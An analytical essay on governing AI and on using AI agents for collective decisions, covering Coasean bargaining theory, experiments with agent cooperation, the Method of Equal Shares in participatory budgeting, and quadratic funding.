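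Until then, he wants AI companies to help the police identify people who try to misuse their systems. This is hard to reconcile with his promise of a fully private mode in which even Meta cannot see what people do, because a company cannot report misuse it cannot see. Society would have to decide how much privacy to give up for safety. People could not each decide for themselves, because criminals would choose the private mode.

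### Why biology is different

Zuckerberg also expects wide access to scientific AI to reduce biological risks in the long term, as science advances. Protection takes longer in biology than in cybersecurity. A programmer can fix a software flaw once and send the fix to a billion computers overnight, but a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and delivered, and people may refuse it.

He also recommends humility about these risks, because history offers few precedents. Bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, he writes, but have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because cyberattacks are more profitable. If harmful examples begin to appear, he thinks society should adjust its strategy. Meanwhile, AI companies should keep reducing the risks in their models. Governments should concentrate on approving new treatments faster and on controlling the physical production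 and distribution of dangerous materials, which he thinks will be easier than controlling knowledge.

The good record is only partly reassuring. Suppose a million people had the necessary skills for the past 30 years and none caused a catastrophe. When an event has never occurred, statisticians use a rule of thumb to put an upper limit on its risk: they divide three by the number of observations. With 30 million person-years, we could be about 95% confident that the yearly risk per person was below one in ten million. But if 8 billion people had the same ability, a risk just below that limit would mean almost 800 catastrophes a year. The true risk is probably far lower, but we could not conclude from a record of this length that it was as low as one in 800 billion.

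Waiting for examples of harm is a sensible policy when the first ones are likely to be small. It works for most new products because a regulator can step in after a few people are injured. It would be a bad policy if the first example could kill millions, and Zuckerberg gives no reason to expect that the first harm from AI would be small.

His preference for physical controls is easier to defend. These controls would leave people free to ask an AI about biology and would also stop dangerous people who don't use AI. But they are no more divisible than a restriction on models. If ninety-nine suppliers check their customers and one does not, dangerous customers will go to that one. A single country that let its suppliers opt out would end the arrangement, so physical controls also need agreement between governments.

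### Who should make the common rules

If some decisions about AI have to bind everyone, then everyone may have a claim to make those decisions together. The philosophers Thomas Christiano (not the AI researcher Paul Christiano) and Niko Kolodny give different reasons for thinking that each person must have an equal say.

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Christiano begins with people who live under the same institutions and disagree about how to arrange them. Everyone is fallible, and people tend to confuse what is good for them with what is good for everybody. If Meta's directors decide which functions to release, a nurse may suspect that the criteria suit people like the directors, even if the directors did their best to be fair. Giving everyone an equal vote shows publicly that nobody's interests or judgment count for less.

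In *Rule Over None* (2014), Kolodny is concerned more with hierarchy than with whether a vote helps people get what they want, since a single vote rarely changes the result. If some people have more power than others over decisions that everyone must obey, they are to that extent the others' superiors. On this argument, the nurse could object to the directors even if they were never biased or mistaken.

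Neither argument requires millions of people to vote on technical details. Christiano would have citizens choose the aims of policy and let representatives and experts decide much of how to achieve them. Voters might decide how much risk to accept for faster medical research, and biologists could then judge which functions exceed that limit.

Deciding who should vote is harder. A pathogen released in one country could kill people in every other country, so the argument seems to imply that all of them should have a say in what AI companies publish. No institution lets eight billion people decide together. A vote within the United States would make American citizens more equal to one another but leave Kenyans as dependent on American decisions as before.

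Libertarians reply that an equal say does not make it legitimate to rule over other people. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick tells the story of a slave whose master gradually becomes kinder and then hands his power over to his 10,000 other slaves. They vote on what the slave must do, and in the end they let him vote as well. Nozick asks at what point he stopped being a slave. On this view, a majority may forbid a person's use of AI only if it violates someone's rights, and such a use is wrong whatever the majority thinks.

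This reply works well when people use AI for poems or tax returns. It is less clear how it applies to risk, because someone who asks an AI about a dangerous virus may never harm anybody. Nozick thought a society could ban some risky actions if it compensated the people the ban disadvantaged. It could ban people with epilepsy from driving, for example, but would have to help pay for taxis. Similarly, a hospital that loses access to a useful AI function for public safety might be owed free help from people who still have it. But somebody has to decide how much risk is too much, and reasonable people with the same respect for rights will choose different limits.

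The economist James Buchanan would settle such questions by agreement instead of majority vote. He treated a proposed reform as a hypothesis that people refute by withholding their consent (Liberty Fund, 2013). A reformer must start from the existing situation and compensate those who would lose. In the example of the thousand people, universal contribution passes this test because everyone gains. If one man did not care about safety, the others could easily pay him for his unit.

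But once people know that objectors receive payment, they have a reason to pretend to object. Requiring everyone's agreement also fails when one of the thousand wants to cause a catastrophe, since nobody should have to buy his consent to a ban. And Buchanan's test starts from the existing situation, in which a few companies hold most of the world's AI compute. They could refuse to divide it or demand its full price, so the test protects people from a majority but gives them no claim to an equal share.

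## Whether personal agents could bargain in place of voting

A majority vote gives someone who barely cares about a decision as much weight as someone whose health depends on it. In a private deal, people who care more can offer or demand more. Deals among thousands of people are usually too hard to arrange, but Krier thinks personal agents could make them easy enough. People could then bargain over many of the conflicts that governments now settle with rules.

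In one of his examples, a family has a child with asthma, so their agent charges any diesel truck a high price to use their street. A delivery truck's agent compares this price with the cost of a detour, and pays the family and their neighbours only if the detour would cost more. If a woman in labour needs the same street, the agents let her through for free. A traffic ban would either stop her or need an exception for every such case.

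### Coase's claim

Krier takes the idea from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people would put resources to their most valuable use whichever side the law favoured. One of Coase's examples was an English doctor who built a consulting room against the wall of a confectioner's kitchen and then couldn't hear his patients' chests over the machinery. The court ordered the confectioner to stop. But if the machines were worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor, the confectioner could have paid the doctor to put up with the noise. If the confectioner had won the case and quiet had been worth more, the doctor could have paid him to stop.

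Economists call this the *Coase theorem*, although Medema (2020) points out that they disagree about exactly what it assumes and claims. To illustrate the usual version, suppose a factory would gain $1.2 million by operating, and its smoke would do $100 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, or $1 million in total. Another factory would do the same harm but gain only $800,000.

| | Residents have a right to clean air | Factory has a right to pollute |
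|---|---|---|
| Factory would gain $1.2 million | It runs and pays residents $1 million to $1.2 million | It runs and pays nothing |
| Factory would gain $800,000 | It does not run, and nobody pays | It does not run, and residents pay it $800,000 to $1 million |

The more profitable factory runs and the less profitable one doesn't, whichever side has the legal right. The law only determines who ends up richer. A vote might do worse, because if the residents voted on the more profitable factory without any offer of payment, they would all vote against it and miss a deal that could have paid each of them $110 for $100 of harm.

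### What cheap negotiation would change

The profitable factory's deal creates $200,000 of gains to share, or $20 per resident. If it costs more than $20 to find a resident, explain the offer and sign a contract with her, the deal isn't worth making. Krier has a strong case that agents could make such a deal easier to carry out. He suggests they might do for pennies work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today. At five cents per resident, the whole negotiation would cost $500. Agents could also hold the factory's money in escrow and release it automatically, so residents wouldn't have to chase their payments.

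*Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2001) examines a problem that cheap agents would also reduce. People often have to spend money before they can start to bargain. Suppose two neighbours could gain $10 from a deal and would split it equally, but one must first spend $6 on preparation and the other $1. The deal is worth more than the $7 it costs to prepare, but the first neighbour would lose $1 by taking part. They could negotiate over who pays for the preparation, but that negotiation would also need preparation. If agents cut the costs to six cents and one cent, both neighbours would gain. The problem would return only for tiny deals, such as the fraction-of-a-cent payments for cleaner electricity that Krier imagines.

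### Ten thousand signatures

If every resident has a right to clean air, the factory needs 10,000 signatures. If each resident independently has a 1% chance of refusing, perhaps because she distrusts the company, the chance that everybody signs is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44. With 100 residents, it would be 37%. For all 10,000 to have a 50% chance of signing, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about 1 in 14,000.

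Other residents may hold out for money. Once 9,999 people have signed for $100 each, the factory can still afford to pay $200,100 for the last signature, so everyone would like to sign last. If just three people insist on $100,000 each, the factory can't pay them all. Faster negotiation doesn't help, and an agent that bargains hard for its user may even hold out better than she would.

Holdouts don't always appear. In 2002, American Electric Power agreed to pay about $20 million to buy out Cheshire, an Ohio village of about 220 people beside one of its coal plants. Nearly all the homeowners sold, and a few residents stayed. But the company didn't need everyone to sign, because the plant was already running and each sale left fewer people who might sue. A refusal is a much bigger problem when it can stop the whole project.

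### Staying out of the deal

When the factory has the right to pollute, each resident has a reason to stay out of the bargaining. If the factory would gain $800,000 by polluting, all 10,000 residents could split the cost of stopping it, each paying $80 to avoid $100 of harm. But a resident who stays out gets the same clean air without paying if the others stop the factory.

The economists Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson argued in *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997) that earlier accounts of voluntary bargaining had overlooked people's freedom to choose whether to take part. In their model of a public good, each person first makes that choice, and only those who take part then bargain. The results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs can eliminate the efficient result.

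The factory example shows why. If 8,000 residents take part, they only break even, so at least 8,001 must join for them to gain anything. If more than 8,001 take part, any one of them can leave, keep her money and still get clean air. At exactly 8,001, nobody wants to leave, because the deal would collapse. But each resident then pays $99.99 to avoid $100 of harm, a gain of about one cent. If taking part costs her another two cents, she is better off staying out. Krier's agents could therefore be too expensive even at pennies each.

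Excluding people who don't pay may not solve this. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) studied *club goods*, which people can be excluded from using, such as a private swimming pool. They found examples in which the only equilibrium was inefficient even though property rights were clear and bargaining cost nothing. Some people did better by letting others build the pool and negotiating for access afterwards.

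Many residents would contribute anyway because they thought it fair. But if a resident tells her agent to get her the best deal, it may advise her to stay out.

### What the other side doesn't know

The example so far assumes everyone knows that the smoke does $100 of harm to each resident. In practice, people know their own losses better than anyone else does, and they can gain by misstating them. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that this can prevent even two people from making deals that would benefit both.

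Suppose a delivery firm wants to use a noisy loading bay tonight, and a neighbour has the right to refuse. Her loss from the noise and the firm's gain are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and each side knows only its own figure. They write down their prices at the same time, and if the firm's offer is higher than her demand, the firm pays her the average of the two.

In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite discuss, the neighbour asks for two-thirds of her loss plus $25, and the firm offers two-thirds of its gain plus about $8.33. If she would lose $40 and the firm would gain $60, she asks for $51.67 and it offers $48.33. The deal fails, although it would have made them $20 better off in total. A deal happens only if the firm's gain exceeds her loss by at least $25, so about 44% of the worthwhile deals fail. The failed deals are the least valuable ones, so the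 two sides still get about 84% of the possible gains.

Changing the rules of the negotiation cannot make it fully efficient. The theorem covers every procedure in which either side may walk away and no outsider adds money, so it applies even to agents that exchange a million offers a second. For this reason, *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) treats private information as a fundamental transaction cost. The result has exceptions. If everyone knows that the firm would gain more than $100 and the neighbour would lose less than $100, a price of $100 suits both. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) also shows that efficient deals become possible if people dislike risk strongly enough, or if their wealth affects their choices enough.

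Using agents would not remove the incentive to exaggerate losses. An agent that has read its user's messages may know how much the noise bothers her, but she will prefer one that exaggerates if that gets her a better deal. The privacy technology that Krier mentions could prove that a figure came from her agent without revealing who she is, but not that the figure is her true loss.

The difficulty grows with the number of people. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement, when each person's gain or loss is private and independent of the others'. They found that as the group grows, the chance that it agrees when yes is the efficient answer falls toward zero. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that yes is efficient.

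For example, suppose half the residents lose $50 from the smoke and half lose $150, but only the residents know which. The total is still $1 million, less than the factory's gain of $1.2 million. If the factory offers everyone $120, those who lose $150 refuse. If it promises to cover whatever loss people report, those who lose $50 also report $150, because one false report among 10,000 will hardly affect whether the deal goes ahead. The factory would have to pay everyone $150, or $1.5 million in total, so it abandons the deal.

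### When neighbours' losses are related

Neighbours' losses from pollution are often correlated. If smoke is more poisonous than people thought, for example, it hurts many of them at once. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, showed that a mediator can use this correlation to check people's claims against one another. In his model, a large group can reach the efficient decision without anyone having to pay in, provided that the mediator's budget only has to balance on average.

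This is the best theoretical reply to Mailath and Postlewaite, but it requires unusual payments. In the simplest version, each resident is either harmed or not, and harmed residents receive money only if all 10,000 report harm. Suppose that each harmed resident loses $100 and that every possible proportion of harmed residents is equally likely. A harmed resident then has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being paid, so under Pesendorfer's formula her payment must be about $500,000 to be worth $100 on average. The bill for the whole town would also average only about $500,000, but about once in 10,000 times it would be $5 billion. Few people would accept such a small chance of payment in return for breathing smoke. Pesendorfer also finds that a large group still has some chance of agreeing if the budget must balance every time.

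Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, reach a more pessimistic result, although they also let neighbours' losses be related. In their model, people may know a lot about the house next door, but the average loss in the whole town is public knowledge, so the mediator learns little about the rest of the town from one person's claim. Their procedures use what people report but not who they are. As the group grows, voluntary bargaining under these procedures either leaves things almost as they were or violates some people's rights. Pesendorfer's mediator does better because the residents are uncertain about how harmful the smoke is, which is common to them all.

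Oil fields suggest that the problem is real. When many landowners pump from the same field, each hurries to take the oil before the neighbours do, and together they recover less than a single operator would. Owners generally agreed that joint management would be efficient. Yet Lehrer and Neeman report that in 1975, more than a century after Americans first struck oil, up to 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were not fully under joint management. Most of these disputes involved far fewer than 10,000 people, but each landowner had much more than $100 at stake, and so had good reason to fight over her share.

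### Clubs, taxes and payments for vetoes

Krier knows that people may demand absurd prices and proposes three remedies. In the simplest, a bargaining club, each resident privately enters the lowest amount she would accept. Software combines the amounts into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same payment if the deal goes ahead. He argues that exaggerating would then gain a resident nothing and could make the deal fail.

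Whether this works depends on what happens to someone who would need more than the common payment. Suppose the factory offers each person $110, but a family with an asthmatic child would need $2,000 to accept the smoke. If the club respects the family's refusal, it still needs unanimity, and the holdout problem remains. If it doesn't, the family has to accept the smoke for $110.

A club that lets a large majority bind the rest can easily succeed. If each resident has a 1% chance of refusing, a rule that requires 98% to agree will almost certainly be met. People would also have little reason to misstate their minimum, because the software only checks whether it is above or below $110. But each minimum then counts only as a yes or no vote on the factory's offer, so the club is holding a referendum in which the losers receive money.

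Krier says that the club would let the group speak with one voice "without surrendering property rights". That is true if everyone joined voluntarily and knew the rule beforehand, as when people buy a flat in a building with a residents' association. But anyone who expects to want more than the common payment does better to stay outside and keep her veto. The club therefore has the same problem as Dixit and Olson's bargainers unless it can bind outsiders, in which case it is making a collective decision. Oklahoma, for example, passed a law that let a sufficient majority of owners in an oil field bind the others, while Texas had no such law.

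People who lose their veto can also end up worse off. According to Marciano (2017), no agreement can meet three conditions at once: no single victim has a veto, every victim is fully compensated, and no group could do better by making a separate deal. A compensated referendum may still be a good idea, because it would compensate the asthmatic family if the factory opened, while an ordinary vote would give them nothing. But an ordinary vote might also have protected them by keeping the factory closed.

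Krier's next remedy is a yearly tax on the price people claim, known as a *Harberger tax* after the economist Arnold Harberger. A resident who says she would need $10 million to accept a new building nearby would have to pay a percentage of that amount every year. The tax makes absurd claims expensive, but it encourages honest ones only at the right rate. Suppose the tax is 2% and there is a 10% chance each year that a buyer will pay the price a resident names. Adding $100 to the price costs her $2 in tax and brings in $10 on average, unless the higher price puts the buyer off, so she has a reason to exaggerate. If the tax is 20%, she has a reason to claim less than her true loss. The rate should be close to the chance of a sale, which nobody knows for a new factory. Honest people also have to pay the tax. At 2%, a family that truly needs $20,000 to accept the factory's smoke would pay $400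 a year to keep a right it already had.

Finally, anyone who vetoes a project would have to compensate the people who lose by the veto. Krier has in mind homeowners who block new housing. They gain a great deal, while many other people each lose a little through higher rents or longer commutes, and may not know it. The idea is attractive because agents could find these people and add up their losses, which ordinary planning disputes tend to ignore.

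In the factory case, suppose 100 residents block a deal at $110. The other 9,900 each lose a gain of $10, and the factory loses a profit of $100,000. The total loss is $199,000, so each objector owes $1,990 for refusing smoke that does her $100 of harm. She formally keeps her veto, but the right to decide has in effect passed to the factory. The factory also has a reason to exaggerate its lost profit, so the remedy for false claims relies on other claims that may also be false. Unlike club membership, this payment and the tax must be compulsory, because the people they are meant to restrain would decline to join.

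### Who starts with the right

Coase's claim that the legal starting point doesn't affect the final use of resources assumes that people's wealth doesn't change their decisions. Krier concedes that wealth does change them. In his example, a poor farmer who needs cash at once accepts a low price from a rich factory for the right to pollute.

Suppose the factory would gain $800,000 from running, and each of the 10,000 residents would demand $100 to accept the smoke but could afford only $30 to stop it. If the residents have the right to clean air, they ask for $1 million and the factory stays closed. If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents can raise at most $300,000 and it runs. Whether the residents get clean air therefore depends on who had the right at the start.

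This weakens one of Krier's main hopes for bargaining. He complains that a polluter is more likely to build in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, a wealthy resort area near New York, even if the harm is greater in the favela. He wants agents to form a kind of digital union that names a price for the whole community. The union would stop the polluter from dealing with residents one by one, but the price would still reflect how badly its members need money, so the favela might still be the cheapest place to pollute.

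People also tend to demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the *endowment effect*. Krier leaves open whether an agent should correct for this or represent its user's preferences as they are.

The choice of starting rights can determine whether people tell the truth. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, points out that residents exaggerate their losses when the factory has to pay them and understate their losses when they have to pay the factory. He therefore suggests dividing the right. Suppose the factory may run at up to 60% of its capacity and needs the residents' agreement to go higher. A resident does not know beforehand whether the final deal will raise production, in which case she is paid, or lower it, in which case she pays. Her reasons to exaggerate and to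 understate then counteract each other.

Neeman proves that with a suitable division and a good mediator, residents and factory can sometimes reach the efficient level voluntarily. When they can't, he finds that only a little coercion is needed. Where a voluntary solution exists, a range of divisions usually works, so lawmakers need not find one exact figure. This result is more favorable to Krier than any of the other theorems, since it suggests that bargaining can succeed in large groups. But it depends on a legislature or court to pick a division within that range, and sometimes to compel people to take part.

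### Experiments with groups of agents

The theorems assume agents that make no mistakes, but experiments have tested how real ones behave. Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which AI agents shopped for customers and sold for businesses (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). In their experiments, 100 customer agents could search 300 business agents for meals or home repairs, ask questions, compare offers and pay. The researchers invented the customers' wishes and the businesses' prices, so they could calculate how good each purchase was.

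The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool showed them the most suitable businesses. They did worse with ordinary search and more choices, and all the models tended to accept the first proposal they received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. If agents behaved like this in Krier's world, a truck with a fast agent might win use of the street before the family's other neighbours had made an offer. Newer models may compare offers more patiently, but the result shows that easy communication doesn't guarantee a careful search.

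Agents have also struggled to share a common resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues put five AI agents in charge of a lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left at the end of each month doubled, up to that limit, so the agents could safely catch 50 tonnes a month, or 10 each. Most models soon emptied the lake, and even the best kept their resources going in fewer than 54% of runs. Letting the agents talk to each other helped a good deal, which supports Krier's emphasis on communication. Prompting them to ask what would happen if everybody acted as they did also helped.

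Agents that reason more can cooperate less. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave AI players 100 points, which they could keep or put in a common pool. The researchers doubled the pool and divided it equally, so players in groups of more than two faced the same temptation to freeload as the thousand people in the safety example. An OpenAI model that answered directly contributed 96% of the time, while one that reasoned step by step contributed 20% of the time. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in repeated games where players could join a group that punished freeloaders. Some ordinary models kept cooperating, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 often did not.

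These models are old, and neither result shows that all reasoning models are selfish. But the generous models may not be good personal agents either. A resident who asks her agent to look after her interests might object if it gave away her money 96% of the time. A perfectly loyal agent has the same reason to free-ride as its user, so making agents more loyal could reduce cooperation between their users.

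Coalitions depend on agents persuading one another and getting members to follow shared norms. A contest described by Smith and colleagues (2025) tested these skills in simulated stories, including one where workers had to decide whether to strike together. The agents had particular trouble in situations that required persuading others or enforcing shared norms. Krier's coalition of 10,000 residents could form instantly, but it would need these skills to stay together once the factory started making private offers.

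### Rules for the agents' market

Easier bargaining can also create new problems. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect agents to make it easier to search, communicate and write contracts, but warn of congestion and less transparent prices. A reader of Krier's essay gives the example of job applications. If an agent can write a tailored application with no effort from the applicant, people apply for far more jobs, and employers find it harder to tell who really wants one, because the effort of applying used to be some evidence of that. If 100 applicants each send 50 applications instead of five, employers have 5,000 to read instead of 500, for the same number of jobs.

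Shahidi and colleagues also suggest that if agents make it easy to find out what people want, confirm who they are and enforce contracts, organisers can run kinds of markets that were too complicated before. An employer could, for instance, let each verified applicant mark just three applications as serious. That would restore some of the lost information, but only because someone set a limit that every applicant must obey.

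Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that somebody should intervene earlier, when people choose their agents. In one invented example, two parties to a contract can each pick an expensive model or a cheap one, and one of them can also use a tool that looks up market prices. The tool mainly helps its user take a larger share. Both parties pick the cheap model, the one with access to the tool uses it, and each ends up with 3.90 units. Both would have done better with expensive models and no tool, getting 3.91 and 4.23 units.

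If the platform bans the tool, both parties still choose cheap models, but the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. One party goes from 3.90 to 4.62, while the party that loses its tool drops slightly, to 3.85, and so would not have agreed to the ban without compensation. A mediator with authority can therefore raise the total when voluntary bargaining might not.

Mediators can sometimes manage without bans. In another of their examples, two parties must choose whether their agents will negotiate in ordinary language or in a fixed format. Each prefers a different option, but both lose if they choose differently. The mediator can promise a large bonus to any party that chooses ordinary language when the other does not. Ordinary language is then the better choice for each party, whatever the other does, and since both choose it, the mediator never has to pay. Alternatively, the mediator can toss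 a coin and recommend the same option to both, giving each an equal chance of getting the one they prefer. Neither has a reason to ignore the recommendation, since a mismatch would hurt them both.

These methods work best where the parties have a common interest in agreeing. Two companies can choose a format by coin toss, but the asthmatic family has no reason to accept the smoke on a coin toss, because it would rather have no deal. Payments also need a mediator whom people trust to pay, and Madmon and Tennenholtz note that open-source and decentralised systems often have nobody with that power.

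### What Krier leaves to government

Krier still wants a state to guarantee the framework for bargaining, but not to plan the results. If a trucking company refuses to pay for using the street, a court has to make it pay. The state would also protect people from violence and enforce the ban he wants on catastrophic uses of AI.

He also keeps a place for voting. Agents could bargain with money over matters such as delivery routes, while each person would have an equal vote on community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood. But elsewhere in the essay, he says a developer could pay homeowners to consent to an ugly building in their residential neighbourhood. That case fits both methods, so somebody has to choose between them before the agents begin. Under bargaining, unlike voting, the result depends partly on how much money the homeowners and the developer have. Using bargaining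 to choose the method would therefore already favour the side with more money.

Krier acknowledges another limit, which the economist Daron Acemoglu has discussed in work on the political Coase theorem. A government can promise not to misuse its power tomorrow, but no court above it can enforce the promise. If citizens gave up their right to vote on AI in exchange for a permanent share of compute, they would have no vote with which to punish the government for taking the shares back. Krier hopes that agents would make such a betrayal harder by auditing public spending and exposing corruption, but exposure deters a government mainly when citizens can remove it.

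## Pooling equal shares to fund common projects

When a majority decides how to spend a common budget, the minority may get nothing. Giving everyone a private share instead leaves common projects short of money, because each person gains by letting others pay. As a compromise, some cities have tried giving each person control of an equal part of a public budget that can be spent only on common purposes, such as parks or election campaigns. Because nobody can keep the money, people have less reason to withhold it.

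### The Method of Equal Shares

In *participatory budgeting*, residents propose projects for their city and vote on them. Most cities fund the project with the most votes, then the next, and so on until the money runs out. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) illustrates the weakness of this rule with an invented city of four districts. If people vote only for projects in their own district, the most populous district wins the whole $400,000 budget, and 280,000 people elsewhere get nothing. Many cities therefore split the budget between districts in advance. But a cyclist in the north and a cyclist in the south can't combine their votes for a bike trail, and a project on a boundary loses the support of everyone on the other side.

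Peters and his co-authors instead divide the budget among people, using a rule now known as the Method of Equal Shares. Suppose ten voters have a budget of 100. Six of them support a gym, a bike path and a skate park, which cost 30 each, and the other four support a library, which costs 40. Funding the projects with the most votes first would spend 90 on the three sports projects and leave too little for the library.

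Under equal shares, each voter starts with 10. In each round, the method picks the most-voted project that its supporters can still afford and splits the cost among them as evenly as possible.

| Round | Project funded | Each of the six pays | Each of the six has left | Each of the four pays | Each of the four has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gym | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | Bike path | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
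| 3 | Library | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The skate park has six votes and the library four, but the skate park's six supporters have already spent their money, so the library is funded instead. The six direct 60% of the budget and the library's four supporters direct 40%. This is fairer, but the six lose a project. If we count one point whenever a voter gets a project they voted for, funding the projects with the most votes scores 18 and equal shares scores 16.

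The method works without identifying groups of voters in advance. Peters and colleagues prove that if all members of a group support the same list of projects, and their part of the budget could pay for the whole list, then at least one member must get as many projects they voted for as the list contains. The guarantee directly covers only one member, but when all projects cost the same, it can be applied again to the rest of the group, so it ends up protecting many of them. The method can still fail groups whose members each like most of a list but not all of it. *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2026) tries to narrow this gap.

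The order of funding also matters. In their original version, Peters and colleagues picked whichever project cost each supporter the least. Suppose six of the ten voters want a hall that costs 60, and two of those six also want a bench that costs 10. The bench costs its supporters 5 each and the hall costs 10 each, so the bench comes first. The six then have only 50 left and can't afford the hall. The version described in *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* goes by the number of votes, so it funds the hall first. That rule is better if people who vote for both usually care more about the hall.

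Either version can leave money unspent. If one of the four library supporters changes her mind, the other three have only 30 between them, so the library fails and 40 goes unused. In real elections, the basic method spends only 45% of the budget on average, according to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024). The usual remedy is to pretend that everyone has more money, raising the pretended shares as long as the total cost stays within the real budget. With 14 each, the three have 42 and can buy the library. The six have 84, which still isn't enough for a third sports project, so the whole 100 is spent.

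### Wieliczka and Aarau

Wieliczka, a Polish town near Kraków, was the first city to use the method, in April 2023. Świecie, also in Poland, and Aarau in Switzerland used it later that year. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) compares the results with what the same ballots would have produced if funding had gone to the projects with the most votes.

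| | Voters | Projects on the ballot | Funded by equal shares | Funded by most votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wieliczka | 6,586 | 64 | 30 | 23 |
| Aarau | 1,703 | 33 | 17 | 7 |
| Świecie | 2,553 | 22 | 17 | 9 |

*Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023), an analysis by a team that included the method's inventors, reports that 18% of voters in Wieliczka got none of the projects they had voted for. Under the usual rule, it would have been 28%, and the south of the municipality would have had no projects. Voters got an average of 1.61 of their chosen projects, instead of 1.47 under the usual rule. The usual rule doesn't take cost into account, so a large part of the budget can go to one expensive project when several cheaper ones would please more people.

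Aarau had such a project, a "wild bees' paradise" that would have taken 40% of the budget. It was the third most popular project, with support from 34% of voters. It lost under equal shares because its supporters started with only 34% of the money.

In surveys, the share of Aarau voters who preferred equal shares to the usual rule rose from 54% before the vote to 80% afterwards, and the share who thought it fairer rose from 45% to 89%. Even those who had backed the bees preferred equal shares. These results are less clear than they look, because only 41% said it was fair that popular projects have a harder time winning, and Pournaras and colleagues had helped the city design the process. By the end of 2024, Aarau had completed nine of the 17 projects and allowed extra time for five, while three had proved impossible.

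Turnout was low in all three places. About 8% of Świecie's 32,800 inhabitants voted. In Aarau, 22% of the voters did not officially live in the town, so only about 6% of its residents took part. Turnout was much lower in Zurich in 2021, where a vote under the usual rule attracted 1,804 voters from a population nearly twenty times Aarau's. But the two cities differ in too many other ways for this to show that equal shares raises turnout.

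Wieliczka's results also show why voters might withhold support from a popular project they like. A nature trail costing 100,000 złoty lost because its supporters had only 93,900 left. Many of them had together spent 40,000 on a more popular project to restore green areas. If some of them had left that project off their ballots and it had won anyway, they could have had both. This tactic is risky for a voter who doesn't know how others will vote, and if too many people try it, the popular project fails. The tactic could become easier if AI agents filled in people's ballots and predicted everyone else's.

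### Quadratic funding

Under the Method of Equal Shares, the size of the public budget doesn't depend on how people vote. *Quadratic funding* instead adds a public subsidy to people's own donations, and the subsidy is larger when more people give. The programmer Vitalik Buterin and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). The amount a project should receive is calculated by taking the square root of each donation, adding the roots and squaring the total. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project should receive (100 × 1)², or $10,000, whereas if one person gives $100, it should receive (√100)², or $100, with no subsidy.

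The formula is meant to solve the free-rider problem. When a hundred people have given $1 each, an extra cent from any one of them raises the project's funding by about a dollar. A self-interested person will give the cent if that extra dollar of funding is worth more than a cent to her. If it is worth exactly one cent to each of the hundred, it is worth a dollar to the group, which is what it costs. Self-interested people therefore fund the project until more money would no longer be worthwhile for the group.

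Somebody has to pay the $9,900 difference, and in practice the money is limited. Gitcoin, a platform that mainly supports open-source software, has used the formula since 2019. It runs rounds with a fixed pool of subsidy, usually between $50,000 and $200,000, as *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) reports, and scales the subsidies down to fit. Suppose the pool is $1,000 and three projects have each collected $100:

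| Donations | Total under the formula | Subsidy under the formula | Subsidy from the $1,000 pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people give $1 each | $10,000 | $9,900 | $971 |
| 4 people give $25 each | $400 | $300 | $29 |
| 1 person gives $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

A large minority gets some of the pool under this formula, but less than its proportional share. If 60 people give $1 each to medicine and 40 give $1 each to art, medicine gets 69% of the pool and art gets 31%.

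The formula's great weakness is that it rewards a donor for posing as many people. If the single donor in the table spreads his $100 over 100 false accounts, his project looks just as popular as the one with 100 real donors. The two then get $493 each, and the honest project has lost nearly half its subsidy. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates the cost of such an attack on quadratic voting, a related system in which people get votes in proportion to the square root of their stake. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange whose token holders vote on its rules, an attacker could match all the honest voting power for about $75,000 by splitting the money among many accounts, compared with about $300 million if votes were proportional to money.

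Personhood credentials could stop fake accounts, but real people can still collude. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) analyzes the case of two project owners who fund each other's projects. If each has $100 and gives half to each project, each project receives (√50 + √50)², or $200. Both owners double their money, even if neither project is useful to anyone else. They need to trust each other, because if one breaks the deal, the other loses $50. But Gitcoin's repeated funding rounds give them a reason to keep the deal, since an owner who cheats a partner in one round loses that partner for the next.

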